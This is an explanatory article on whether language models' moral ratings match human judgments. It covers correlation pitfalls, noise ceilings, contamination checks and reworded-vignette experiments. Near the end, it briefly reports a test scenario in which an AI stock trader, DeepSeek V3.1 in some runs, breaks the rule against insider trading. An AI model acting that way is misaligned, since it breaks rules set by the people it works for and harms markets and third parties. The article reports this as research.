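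The team read GPT-4's explanations for 20 answers that differed from people's and found none that got the facts of the story wrong, so misreading does not seem to explain those differences. On the moral stories, the larger models seemed to apply the same principle whatever the circumstances, and usually favoured doing nothing. This impression comes from a small sample. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages describe only that generation.

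### Why the two results differ

A high correlation (r) is easy to reach when the scenarios range from cruelty to kindness. Suppose a model misses the human mean for each act by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If the human means vary with a standard deviation of 2.3, r will be 2.3 divided by the square root of (2.3² + 0.75²), which is 0.95. If every act is a close call and the human means vary with a standard deviation of only 0.5, errors of the same size give an r of 0.55. Nie and colleagues counted matching labels instead of using r, but the choice of scenarios affects that measure in the same way. A model can be fairly far off on arson and still get the label right, whereas a small error is enough to put a story with 55% approval in the wrong category.

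The two 2023 studies also prompted the model differently. Dillion and colleagues showed it 16 rated examples and asked for a rating on a scale. Nie and colleagues gave no examples in their main comparison and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether an act was permissible. The contrast between 0.95 and 20.2% therefore cannot be attributed to the items alone.

Dillion and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that models match the average human rating less closely where people disagree more. They pooled the errors of four models, including GPT-5, over 204 scenarios. Each extra point of standard deviation in the human ratings went with about one extra point of model error. Some of the scenarios were confusingly worded, though, and the human mean is less certain when raters disagree, so part of the extra error may be noise in the human figures.

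### The same models across eight experiments

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight published studies with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b, usually collecting 100 answers from each model. They averaged each model's answers to every version of a story and correlated those averages with the human ones. One study had only two versions, too few for a correlation. Another used a questionnaire about moral values instead of vignettes, and GPT-4's correlation on it was 0.82. The table shows the other six.

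| What people judged | Averages compared | GPT-4 (95% interval) | Gemini Pro | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a lie is forbidden, permissible or obligatory | 9 | 0.96 (0.82 to 0.99) | 0.82 | – | – |
| Blame and risk, after seeing both a good and a bad outcome | 12 | 0.96 (0.87 to 0.99) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Whether someone broke a rule | 31 | 0.92 (0.83 to 0.96) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
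| Blame and risk, after seeing only one outcome | 12 | 0.84 (0.51 to 0.95) | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Whether someone caused an event | 16 | 0.68 (0.28 to 0.88) | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Whether consent was valid | 9 | 0.58 (−0.14 to 0.90) | 0.13 | – | 0.39 |

A dash means that the model gave too few usable answers.

The experiment on lying has three stories, each in three versions that the original researcher wrote to be judged very differently. In one version of a story, a doctor knows that a dying woman's son has been killed, but wants her to think her son is well because he has no time to comfort her. In another, he wants this so that she can die in peace. In the third, a woman who has had a heart attack asks about her son, who has broken his leg, and her sister knows that the news would kill her. GPT-4 ranked such versions in the same order as people did, which is not surprising.

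The high figures in the second row may be partly due to the method. Some questions about blame and risk used a 0 to 100 scale and others a 1 to 7 scale. If the team correlated the averages without converting them to a common scale, any model that answered on the right scale for each question would get a high r.

In the causation experiment, Billy and Suzy both arrive in a room at 9am and set off a motion detector, although their boss has told Billy to stay away. If the detector needs two people to go off, human raters see Billy as more of a cause than they would if he had been allowed in. All four models showed that effect. If one person is enough, people see Billy as less of a cause when he breaks the rule, presumably because the detector would have gone off without him. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated him as more of a cause. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 rated him as less of a cause, as people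 did, but the difference was not reliable. Even so, both had lower correlations with the human ratings than GPT-4 did across the whole experiment.

In the consent experiment, people were slightly more inclined to accept the consent of a capable person who had not thought the decision through (an average of 6.38) than that of one who had (5.98). GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 rated the two in the opposite order, which is arguably more sensible and is closer to the usual view in law and medical ethics.

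Some of these correlations are based on as few as nine averages, so the differences between rows are uncertain. The interval for GPT-4 on consent runs from slightly below zero to 0.90 and overlaps with the one for lying. Still, the last two experiments have the lowest correlations for every model with a figure for them, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. Almeida and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure the match separately for each kind of judgment and stop making general claims about moral reasoning. Neither of the last two experiments involved rating how wrong an act is, so the type of question may matter as much as how finely balanced the cases are.

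Larger replication efforts show the same weakness. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 reproduced between 73% and 81% of the published main effects in dozens of psychological experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one detail depends on another. For example, breaking a rule makes Billy more of a cause in one version of the story and less of one in the other.

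## What can a high correlation hide?

Finely balanced cases and unusual questions lower a model's correlation with people, but some errors don't affect the correlation and can occur even on the simplest vignettes. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, but not which line. The model's ratings match people's only if the line is the one where its rating of each act equals the human mean.

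### Height and slope

Let h stand for the human mean of a vignette and m for the model's rating. Then

r = cov(h, m) / (SD(h) × SD(m))

SD is the standard deviation across vignettes, not across the people who rated one vignette. The covariance, cov(h, m), is the average over all vignettes of (h − average h) × (m − average m). It is large and positive when the model gives its high ratings to the acts that people rate highly.

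If a model rates every act one point higher, its average also rises by one point. Each rating stays the same distance from the average, so r doesn't change. If the model instead doubles every rating, the covariance and SD(m) both double, and the two cancel in the formula for r. A model can therefore be far too lenient (a fault of height) or exaggerate every judgment (a fault of slope) and still reach r = 1.

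The simplest remedy is to look at the differences, m − h. Their average is the mean signed error, which shows whether the model is too lenient or too harsh overall. Dropping the minus signs before averaging gives the mean absolute error, the number of scale points by which the model typically misses. Medical researchers who want to know whether one measuring device can replace another often use Lin's concordance correlation coefficient:

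CCC = 2 × cov(h, m) / (SD(h)² + SD(m)² + (average h − average m)²)

The coefficient equals 1 only if every pair of scores matches. *Data harmonisation for information fusion in digital healthcare*, a review of ways to combine data from different devices and sites, recommends it over r for measuring how much two datasets differ. According to *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine*, it is r multiplied by a penalty for differences in spread and average. The penalty is 2 / (v + 1/v + u²), where v is the ratio of the two standard deviations and u is the gap between the two averages, divided by the square root of SD(h) × SD(m). If the standard deviations and averages match, v is 1 and u is 0, so the penalty is 1 and the coefficient equals r.

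The table applies these measures to three imaginary models that rate five acts on a scale from −4 to 4. People's mean ratings of the acts are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3.

| Model | Its five ratings | r | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates | −4, −3.5, 0.5, 3.5, 4 | 0.92 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| One point too high | −2, 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
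| Half as far from zero | −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The first model's ratings are off by 1.5 points on average, even though its r is 0.92. Its signed error is close to zero only because it rates bad acts too harshly and good acts too generously, and these errors cancel out. Its concordance is 0.81, which is twice the covariance (6.2) divided by the sum of the two variances (4 and 11.34) and the squared gap between the averages (0.1²).

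Concordance can also hide differences in the size of errors. The third model's errors are about half as large as the first model's, but their concordance is almost the same. Concordance measures errors relative to a denominator that includes the variance of the model's own ratings, so exaggerated ratings increase the denominator and make the errors count for less. Mean absolute error is easier to interpret because it is in scale points, but comparing it across scales of different lengths requires converting it.

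A model can correlate better with human ratings than another model and still have a larger error. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans rate appropriateness from 0 to 9 and asked models to estimate the average ratings. GPT-5 was slightly better than GPT-4.5 at ordering the scenarios, accounting for 91% of the variation in the human averages against 89%, but its estimates were further from those averages, with a mean absolute error of 0.81 points against 0.68.

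Signed errors are most useful when calculated separately for each type of vignette. Kirgis did this for each foundation in the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The models put the foundations in roughly the same order of seriousness as people did. But on average they were harsher than people on violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient on loyalty, authority and sanctity, with the widest gap on loyalty. In an average over the whole set, much of the harshness and leniency would cancel out.

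Models also differ from one another in how high their ratings are overall. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 single words on 14 scales, with five repetitions. They divided the variation in the ratings into a pattern shared by all the models, a constant offset for each model, each model's own reactions to particular words, and noise. They singled out morality among the 14 scales for its substantial offset. Some models therefore rate words as more moral across the board than others do, and a correlation calculated separately for each model would not show this.

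### Sixty situations and nine scores

Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University led a study, published in *Scientific Reports*, that looked for such faults in moral judgments. His team compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (used in Dillion and colleagues' 2023 test) and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings again correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026).

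The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. For good and bad acts, this is the same exaggeration as that of the first model in the table. Exaggeration alone doesn't explain the neutral acts, because stretching the scale around its midpoint would leave their ratings unchanged. The count of 52 measures how often the models missed, but not by how much. A large sample makes the human averages precise, so even a modest gap can be statistically significant.

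The models also reused the same few scores. Across the 60 situations, one model gave only nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Averaging explains part of the difference, because the mean of many people's whole-number ratings, unlike a single rating, can fall almost anywhere between two whole numbers. But Ohio State University reports that people judged some situations with identical model scores very differently, so an experimenter who used the model's ratings as norms to find two equally bad acts could end up with a badly matched pair.

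Clumping, where a model's estimates fall on only a few values, barely affects r. When Strimling and colleagues rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to whole numbers, the share of variation in human ratings that they explained fell only from 89% to 88%. Allowing decimals doesn't always prevent clumping. Every model was invited to use two decimal places, but Claude Sonnet 4's answers still clustered on a few values, including 3.25, 6.75 and 7.85.

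Models also exaggerate on questions that aren't moral. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) asked models how strongly photographs and AI-generated images would make an average person feel particular emotions. On the collection where the models did best, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.82 on average, but the models tended to overestimate how intense people's reactions were. The question was about the average person, so asking models to estimate the average does not by itself prevent exaggeration.

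### Items at the ends of the scale

A few easy items can also dominate the correlation. Suppose that people rate seven acts −3, −3, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 3 and 3, and a model rates them −3, −3, 0.5, 0, −0.5, 3 and 3. The correlation is 0.97 overall but −1 on the three middle acts, where the model reverses people's ratings.

The other measures miss the reversal too. The concordance is also 0.97, and the mean absolute error is only 0.29 points. All of them average over the whole set, so the four extreme acts, which the model rates exactly right, outweigh the rest. The reversal appears only when the middle acts are examined separately.

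A wide range of items raises r in any field. *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* gives this warning, citing the statisticians Bland and Altman.

Bland and Altman's remedy is a plot with one point per item. Each point's height shows the difference between the two scores, and its horizontal position shows their average. A constant error appears as a band of points above or below zero, and exaggeration appears as a sloping band. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which two raters' scores have a rank correlation of 0.94. The Bland–Altman plot shows that one rater overestimates the low values and underestimates the high ones, a pattern that is easy to miss in the ordinary scatter plot. A model that reversed the order of the middle acts would also stand out, because its points would be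 scattered in the middle of the plot and less so at either end.

Correlations among acts with similar ratings are harder to interpret, though, because the differences between their average human ratings are less reliable. A model cannot be expected to match differences that a second group of people would not reproduce.

### The noise ceiling

A vignette's published mean rating differs a little from the mean the whole population would give, because only some people rated it. Even a model that predicted every population mean exactly would therefore have a correlation below 1 with the published means. The noise ceiling is the expected correlation for such a model.

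To estimate it, researchers with access to the individual ratings split the raters of each vignette into two random halves, calculate both sets of means and correlate them. They repeat this with many random splits and average the results. The answer is too low for the full sample, since each half has only half the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

reliability = 2 × r(halves) / (1 + r(halves))

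The reliability is the expected correlation between the published means and the means of a second human sample of the same size. The ceiling for a model is higher, at the square root of the reliability, because a perfect model has no sampling noise of its own.

Suppose 30 people rate each act, their ratings of any one act have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the acts are close calls whose population means have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The mean ratings from two random halves of the raters would correlate at about 0.63. The formula raises this to 0.77, and the square root of that is the ceiling, 0.88. The next table shows how the ceiling changes with the number of raters and the variety of acts.

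| Standard deviation of the acts' population means | Ceiling with 30 raters per act | Ceiling with 100 raters per act |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points (from cruelty to kindness) | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 points (close calls) | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On the close calls with 30 raters, an r of 0.85 would be nearly as high as noise in the human ratings allows. On a wide-ranging set with 100 raters per act, such as Mickelberg and colleagues' statements, an r of 0.95 is well below the limit. It leaves about 10% of the variation in the mean human ratings unexplained, while noise among the raters accounts for less than 1%.

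Researchers can sometimes estimate a ceiling without splitting the ratings in half. *SCRIBE* (2026) used an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between items with the variation among raters of the same item, and its estimates agreed with split-half estimates to within 0.005. If a norming study published only means, standard deviations and numbers of raters, a reader can still estimate the reliability roughly. The variance due to noise is each vignette's squared standard deviation divided by its number of raters, averaged over the set. The reliability is 1 minus the ratio of this noise variance to the total variance of the published means.

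Some researchers leave out the square root. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the reliability itself as the upper limit for an ideal model, which sets the limit too low. In the example of the close calls, a limit of 0.77 would make a model's correlation of 0.85 look impossible.

A model that answers with some randomness adds noise to the comparison. The highest correlation to expect between its ratings and the human ones is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two runs of the model correlate at 0.90, this ceiling for a single run on the close calls falls from 0.88 to 0.83. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how networks judge whether images look authentic, makes a similar adjustment using the average correlation between ten variants of each model. Averaging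 the model's ratings over many runs reduces the noise.

A model that reaches the ceiling may still disagree with the human ratings, because the ceiling is itself a correlation. Mean absolute error is better compared with the typical gap between the mean ratings of two halves of the raters, which was 0.23 points in Dillion and colleagues' 2026 study.

### One model against one person

Some researchers compare a model with the participants themselves rather than with an ideal. They usually find that the model is closer to the group's average than a typical participant is. Strimling and colleagues calculated how far each of their 555 participants was, on average, from the group's mean ratings. GPT-4.5 was closer to the means than all 555. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than 99.5% of participants, GPT-5 was closer than 99.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 was closer than 98%. Restricting the models to whole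 numbers, as the participants had been, reduced these figures by less than 2.5 percentage points.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three models with nearly 700 people who had labelled the moral values expressed in texts from social media, news and forums. The models typically ranked among the best quarter of the labellers.

Predicting the mean rating better than one person does is a weak test, however. Suppose 100 people rate a cruel act. Sixty choose −4, 25 choose −3, ten choose −2, and five, who see some excuse for it, choose 0. The mean is −3.35. A model that answers −4 is too extreme by 0.65 points, but people's own ratings differ from the mean by 0.78 points on average, because those who chose −2 or 0 are far from it. The model is therefore closer to the mean than the average person is, but still too harsh. It would be too harsh on every act of this kind,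 since −4 is the most extreme answer and any other rating moves the mean towards the middle.

Correlation gives the model a further advantage over an individual person. A person's idiosyncrasies scatter their ratings around the group's and so lower their r, but a model's exaggeration doesn't lower its r if it stretches the scale evenly.

Averaging the ratings of just a few people also cancels much of their idiosyncrasy. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses 80 trained raters' scores for how fluently people speak a second language. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.39 on average, and a single rater's scores correlated with the consensus of all 80 at 0.62. The ceiling for a perfect model was 0.99. With raters like these, the mean of two people's scores should correlate with the consensus at about 0.75, the mean of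 five at 0.87 and the mean of ten at 0.93. A model that correlated with the consensus at 0.70 would therefore do better than a typical single rater but worse than the mean of almost any two.

*Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Trott, 2024) uses a measure called the "number needed to beat", the smallest number of people whose averaged ratings reliably correlate better with published norms than GPT-4's ratings do. Trott recruited new people to rate English words that already had published norms, then drew random groups of increasing size, starting with one person, and averaged each group's ratings. It took three people to beat GPT-4 on how concrete a word is, two on how closely two uses of a word are related, and 11 on how positive or negative a word is. On how much a word's form resembles its meaning, it took between five and eight, depending on the statistical test.

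These ratings are of words, not moral vignettes, and the results can depend heavily on the type of correlation. Trott mainly used rank correlation. With Pearson's r, no group he tried beat GPT-4 on how positive or negative the words were. In a newer example, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group's average better than those of 29 of 36 individual participants, yet they were only about as useful as ratings from two participants.

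The tasks were not quite equivalent, because Strimling and colleagues asked the models to predict the average rating but asked participants for their own opinions. The team defends the comparison by arguing that a judgment of what is appropriate on a bus is largely a report of a shared norm. That is plausible for whistling in a lift, but less so for contested moral questions, where people may give their own view even when they know that most others disagree. The team suggests giving people and models the same prediction task.

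The models also tended to err in the same direction on a given scenario, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. For instance, they all rated mumbling at the cinema as far less acceptable than people did. Averaging several models therefore removes less error than averaging the same number of people, whose errors are more independent.

Trott's number, like r, is unaffected by differences in height and slope, but the same idea works with squared error. If individual ratings of an act have a variance of 2.25 (a standard deviation of 1.5), the mean of k people's ratings has an expected squared error of 2.25 / k. In Dillion and colleagues' 2026 study, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but its error of 1.00 is about what we would expect from the mean of two people. Qwen-3-32B's error of 0.57 is about what we would expect from four. A different assumed variance would change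 the numbers of people but not the order of the two models.

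## Do models judge the act described or recognise the wording?

Pearson's r, absolute error and the other measures compare a model's ratings with people's, but they don't reveal how the model produced its ratings. It might judge the act the sentence describes. The sentence may also have been in its training text, perhaps next to people's ratings of it. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items or their published results in a model's training text.

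Models are especially likely to recognise the wording of vignettes, because psychologists publish vignette sets for others to reuse. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, an early paper on simulated experiments, says that the training text should contain no data from the original experiment, since the model may otherwise just repeat them. The paper acknowledges that this rule is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model on a huge collection of text.

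How much the training text could help a model depends on what it contained. The sentence alone would make the wording familiar but would not give the model the human rating. The sentence with its mean rating would let the model repeat the number. A summary of the findings, such as that people blame driverless cars more than human drivers, could help even with a scenario that was not in the training text.

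*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models recalled the items accurately, could score them, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Vignette sets probably circulate less widely than these questionnaires, so we can't assume that models recall them equally well.

### What a leakage check can rule out

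Dillion and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 had memorised their 464 scenarios. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, they gave the model the beginning of a scenario and compared its continuation with the real ending. For the elevator vignette, they would supply the words up to "before" and see whether the model added an elderly neighbour. The continuations differed from the published endings, so the team concluded that the scenarios had not leaked.

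Such a check can catch a model that recites memorised text. If the model had produced the neighbour, and similarly specific endings for other items, leakage would have been the obvious explanation. A different ending is weaker evidence against leakage, because many endings fit the opening of a short sentence, and a model that can't complete the sentence may still recognise it when shown in full. The check also doesn't test whether the model has memorised the ratings, which it would need to cheat.

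The size of the models' errors is better evidence on whether they copy published ratings. In Schröder and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini rated the elevator act at −3.47, while the published mean is −2.08. A model repeating published means would not miss by so much, or exaggerate as consistently as models do. The high correlations are therefore unlikely to come from copied numbers, though a model could still be relying on familiar words that usually go with praise or condemnation.

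*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests exam-style questions for contamination by searching the web for them, rewording them to see whether accuracy falls, and probing the models for stored text. The web search flagged two thirds of the philosophy questions. After rewording, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on ethics questions and 2.1 points on history questions.

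Automatic detectors of leaked test questions are less dependable on moral material. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) tested detection methods on models deliberately trained on known test questions. The methods often raised false alarms on moral scenarios, probably because those questions are so repetitive in form. Vignettes that all begin "You see" or "Person X" could well cause the same false alarms.

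Rewording is the most promising of these methods for vignettes, but moral ratings have no answer key, so researchers have to collect new human ratings for each reworded version.

### Thirty pairs of nearly identical sentences

Schröder and colleagues did this with 30 of the 464 scenarios. They first put them into the same format, so that a sentence beginning "You see a man lashing his pony" became one about Person X. They then reworded each scenario to change its meaning while keeping most of the words, in one case by altering a single letter. Their 374 American raters saw either the originals or the rewordings. Four models rated both: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70b, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on human answers from psychological experiments.

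The team expected the models to go by similarity of wording, and some of the results are striking.

| What Person X did | People, original | People, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
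| Set traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
| Copied a classmate's exam answers / notes about the exam | −2.24 | −1.27 | −3.80 | −2.37 |

People's average rating crossed from one side of neutral to the other on eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. Its rating of the traps still rose by more than two points, and its rating of the copying rose by more than people's did. Four pairs account for about half of the total movement in its ratings, and its ratings of the other 26 hardly changed.

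The next table gives the results for all four models. The "shift" is the average absolute difference between the ratings of the two versions.

| Rater | r with people, originals | r with people, rewordings | r between the model's rewordings and people's originals | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
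| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded sentences matched people's ratings of the original sentences almost perfectly, but matched people's ratings of the reworded sentences far less well.

Even the correlations of 0.46 to 0.64 overstate how well the models judged the reworded acts. People's ratings of the originals correlate with other people's ratings of the rewordings at 0.54, because a changed sentence often keeps some of its moral meaning. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the originals predicted people's ratings of the rewordings at 0.52, and its ratings of the rewordings did so at 0.53, so giving it the changed text barely improved its predictions. Llama improved a little, from 0.55 to 0.64, and Centaur went from 0.56 to 0.61. A later review, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*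 (2025), describes the models' ratings of the two versions as nearly identical. That fits GPT-4o-mini but is too strong for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings moved by more than a point on average.

### Centaur and the limits of training on human answers

If more human data were the remedy, Centaur should have done best. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, then tested it on people whose answers they had held back. Centaur gave the choice a person actually made an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean), compared with about 56% for plain Llama and about 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

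Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur predicted behaviour in types of experiment missing from its training data, including one on moral decisions. The version published in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), describes Centaur as able to simulate behaviour in any experiment "expressible in natural language". On the reworded vignettes, though, Centaur's responses were no closer to people's than those of the Llama model it is based on.

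Experiments on other tasks suggest why good predictions may not carry over. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. A model that followed the order would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of earlier choices, it still did so on two. It must have been using regularities in the sequences, such as how often people repeat their last choice.

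Centaur did predict choices significantly better with the original instructions. But predicting a person's next choice from the previous ones is easier than behaving like a person from the start. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur struggled to reproduce human behaviour when it had to generate the choices itself, even on tasks from its training. None of these tests used moral ratings, so they offer only a possible explanation for Centaur's results on the vignettes.

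### Does the result hold up?

With 30 pairs, the correlations for the rewordings are imprecise. The 95% interval is about 0.12 to 0.70 for GPT-3.5's 0.46 and about 0.36 to 0.81 for Llama's 0.64, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The fall from 0.97 or more is much too large to be due to chance.

Some of the fall in correlation was inevitable because the human means vary less for the rewordings than for the originals. All 30 originals describe clearly good or clearly bad acts, with human means about two points or more from neutral, and a range that wide raises r. The standard deviation of the human means is 2.9 points for the originals and 1.3 for the rewordings. If a model's ratings differed from the human means by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the narrower spread alone would lower its correlation from 0.97 to 0.87, but not to 0.5.

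A more serious problem is that some rewordings are strange. In one, Person X stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. In another, he rescues a tree from an injured kitten. The mean human ratings for nine of the 30 rewordings lie within half a point of neutral, which for sentences like these may reflect puzzlement more than moral judgment. A model might mistake the kitten sentence for a slip and rate the sensible version, as helpful readers often do with odd sentences. That would go against the instructions, which warned both people and models that strange wording was not an error.

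All 30 changes also moved people's ratings towards neutral, making bad acts seem less bad and good acts less good. A rater who agreed with people about the originals and then answered 0 to every rewording would have shifted by 2.9 points, which is closer to the human shift of 2.2 than any model came. The size of a shift is therefore poor evidence of understanding unless the new ratings also match people's.

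The strangeness of some items does not explain the models' errors on the plain ones. Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners is not bizarre, and neither is always paying off debts before buying food for one's children. People's mean rating for the debts item fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.70 to 3.81. When Person X ran on the marathon course in order to win, people approved, but the model gave him −3.90, slightly worse than its score for taking a shortcut.

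Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to similar strings of words and should not be expected to generalise to similar meanings. That claim is broader than their evidence, which shows that four models from 2024 or earlier often followed wording rather than meaning, two of them much more than the others. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on a 2026 model. Schröder and colleagues also note that one familiar weakness, treating opposites such as "good" and "bad" as nearly the same, has become less common as models have grown.

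Some evidence suggests that model size matters for moral scenarios too. The AI company Imbue had built reworded scenarios that earlier models got wrong, and GPT-4 got most of them right, according to Imbue's *llm ethics update*. In one remaining mistake, GPT-4 treated a spot an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose as safe to poke. People also made many errors on these scenarios, often because they misread them. Imbue asked only for verdicts of right or wrong, which is a coarser test than matching a mean human rating.

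Models also closely matched human averages on newly written items, both the altered scenarios of Dillion, Liu and colleagues and the sentences that Cho and colleagues wrote. Recall of published items can't explain that. But the alterations were not designed to keep the wording nearly the same, so a model that relies on salient words would have had more differences in wording to use.

The opposite experiment changes the words and keeps the moral problem. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts from early 2025 to limit overlap with training text. Another model then edited the posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edits and agreed that all 100 preserved the conflict.

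Small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts of four models. This is within the 4% to 13% of verdicts that changed when the models judged the same unedited posts again. Retelling the story from another point of view and removing the forum's jargon altered 24.3%. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since the way a narrator tells a story can be a clue to what happened, but a quarter is a lot if the models were judging only the events.

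Heavier rewriting had a larger effect in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which used a published scenario about an AI stock trader tempted into insider trading. The share of runs in which DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rule against insider trading varied by about 71 percentage points across rewritten versions. Rephrasing the sentences had a large effect, while changing the manager's name had little. Some models' verdicts stayed steady throughout, and the researchers could not tell whether those models had a robust objection to insider trading or had learned in training to recognise this scenario. The same doubt would apply to a model that passed the published beard and prisoner pairs today.

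### A crash that nobody had published

Dillion and colleagues checked old scenarios for leakage. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a new scenario to test whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver for the same accident, as earlier studies had found people do.

The first tests used published scenarios. In a crash scenario originally given to 325 Chinese participants, people had blamed the automated system and its manufacturer more than the human driver (7.92 against 7.42 on a scale from 1 to 10). GPT-4 also blamed the system and manufacturer more (9.01 against 8.30), while GPT-3.5 showed no difference. In four other published accidents, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful than a human driver's but less intentional, whereas American participants had rated it as more intentional.

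In the new scenario, a supermarket's vehicle swerves on a cold and windy day to avoid a car that suddenly changes lane. The supermarket's vehicle goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. Either a driver or a fully automated system is driving it. In November 2023, the team presented the scenario to 259 Chinese adults and to the two models, using 234 separate chat sessions for each model.

| Blame, from 1 to 10 | Human driver | Automated vehicle | Difference |
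|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |

Both models reproduced the human pattern, and did so again when asked who caused the death. They couldn't have been recalling ratings of this crash, because none existed. GPT-3.5 showed the pattern for this crash but not for the published one, which is the opposite of what recall would produce. However, the published vignette was in Chinese and the new one was in English.

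The two versions of the crash also form a pair in which a small change of wording matters morally. GPT-4 was clearly sensitive to the change, and its gap between the two versions was nearly twice as large as people's. But this is one scenario, and the team modelled it on an earlier one. The texts also differed by more than a phrase, because the automated version included a description of such vehicles. Even with a new crash, a model could draw on general knowledge, because much had already been written about people's distrust of driverless cars.

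### Separating recall from judgment

A fair test would vary the wording and meaning of each vignette independently, producing four variants. Ratings of these variants should differ depending on whether models judge the act described or recognise the wording.

| Change to the vignette | If the model judges the act | If the model goes by the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A few words, same meaning | Same rating | Same rating |
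| A few words, different meaning | New rating | Same rating |
| Most words, same meaning | Same rating | Rating may change |
| Most words, different meaning | New rating | Rating may change |

The second and third rows are the informative ones. Schröder and colleagues tested the second and van Nuenen and Sachdeva the third, but they used different models and material, so it is unclear whether one model would fail both.

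The vignettes should be new. For example, *Discerning What Matters* (2025) took scenarios from an unpublished database, had GPT-4o modify them, and had an expert in moral philosophy choose the best 12. It then collected responses from 22 members of the public and a panel of philosophers. About two dozen raters are enough for a first look but would give imprecise means, and scenarios that a model helped write may suit models better than people.

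*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) offers a useful pattern for the pairs. Its 73 moral pairs come in four grades, from a single changed word to a changed context. One pair contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save one's public face. Another 32 pairs on non-moral subjects, such as the weather in Paris, show whether a model reacts to any change, moral or not. The set has no human ratings because the researchers built it to locate moral processing inside models.

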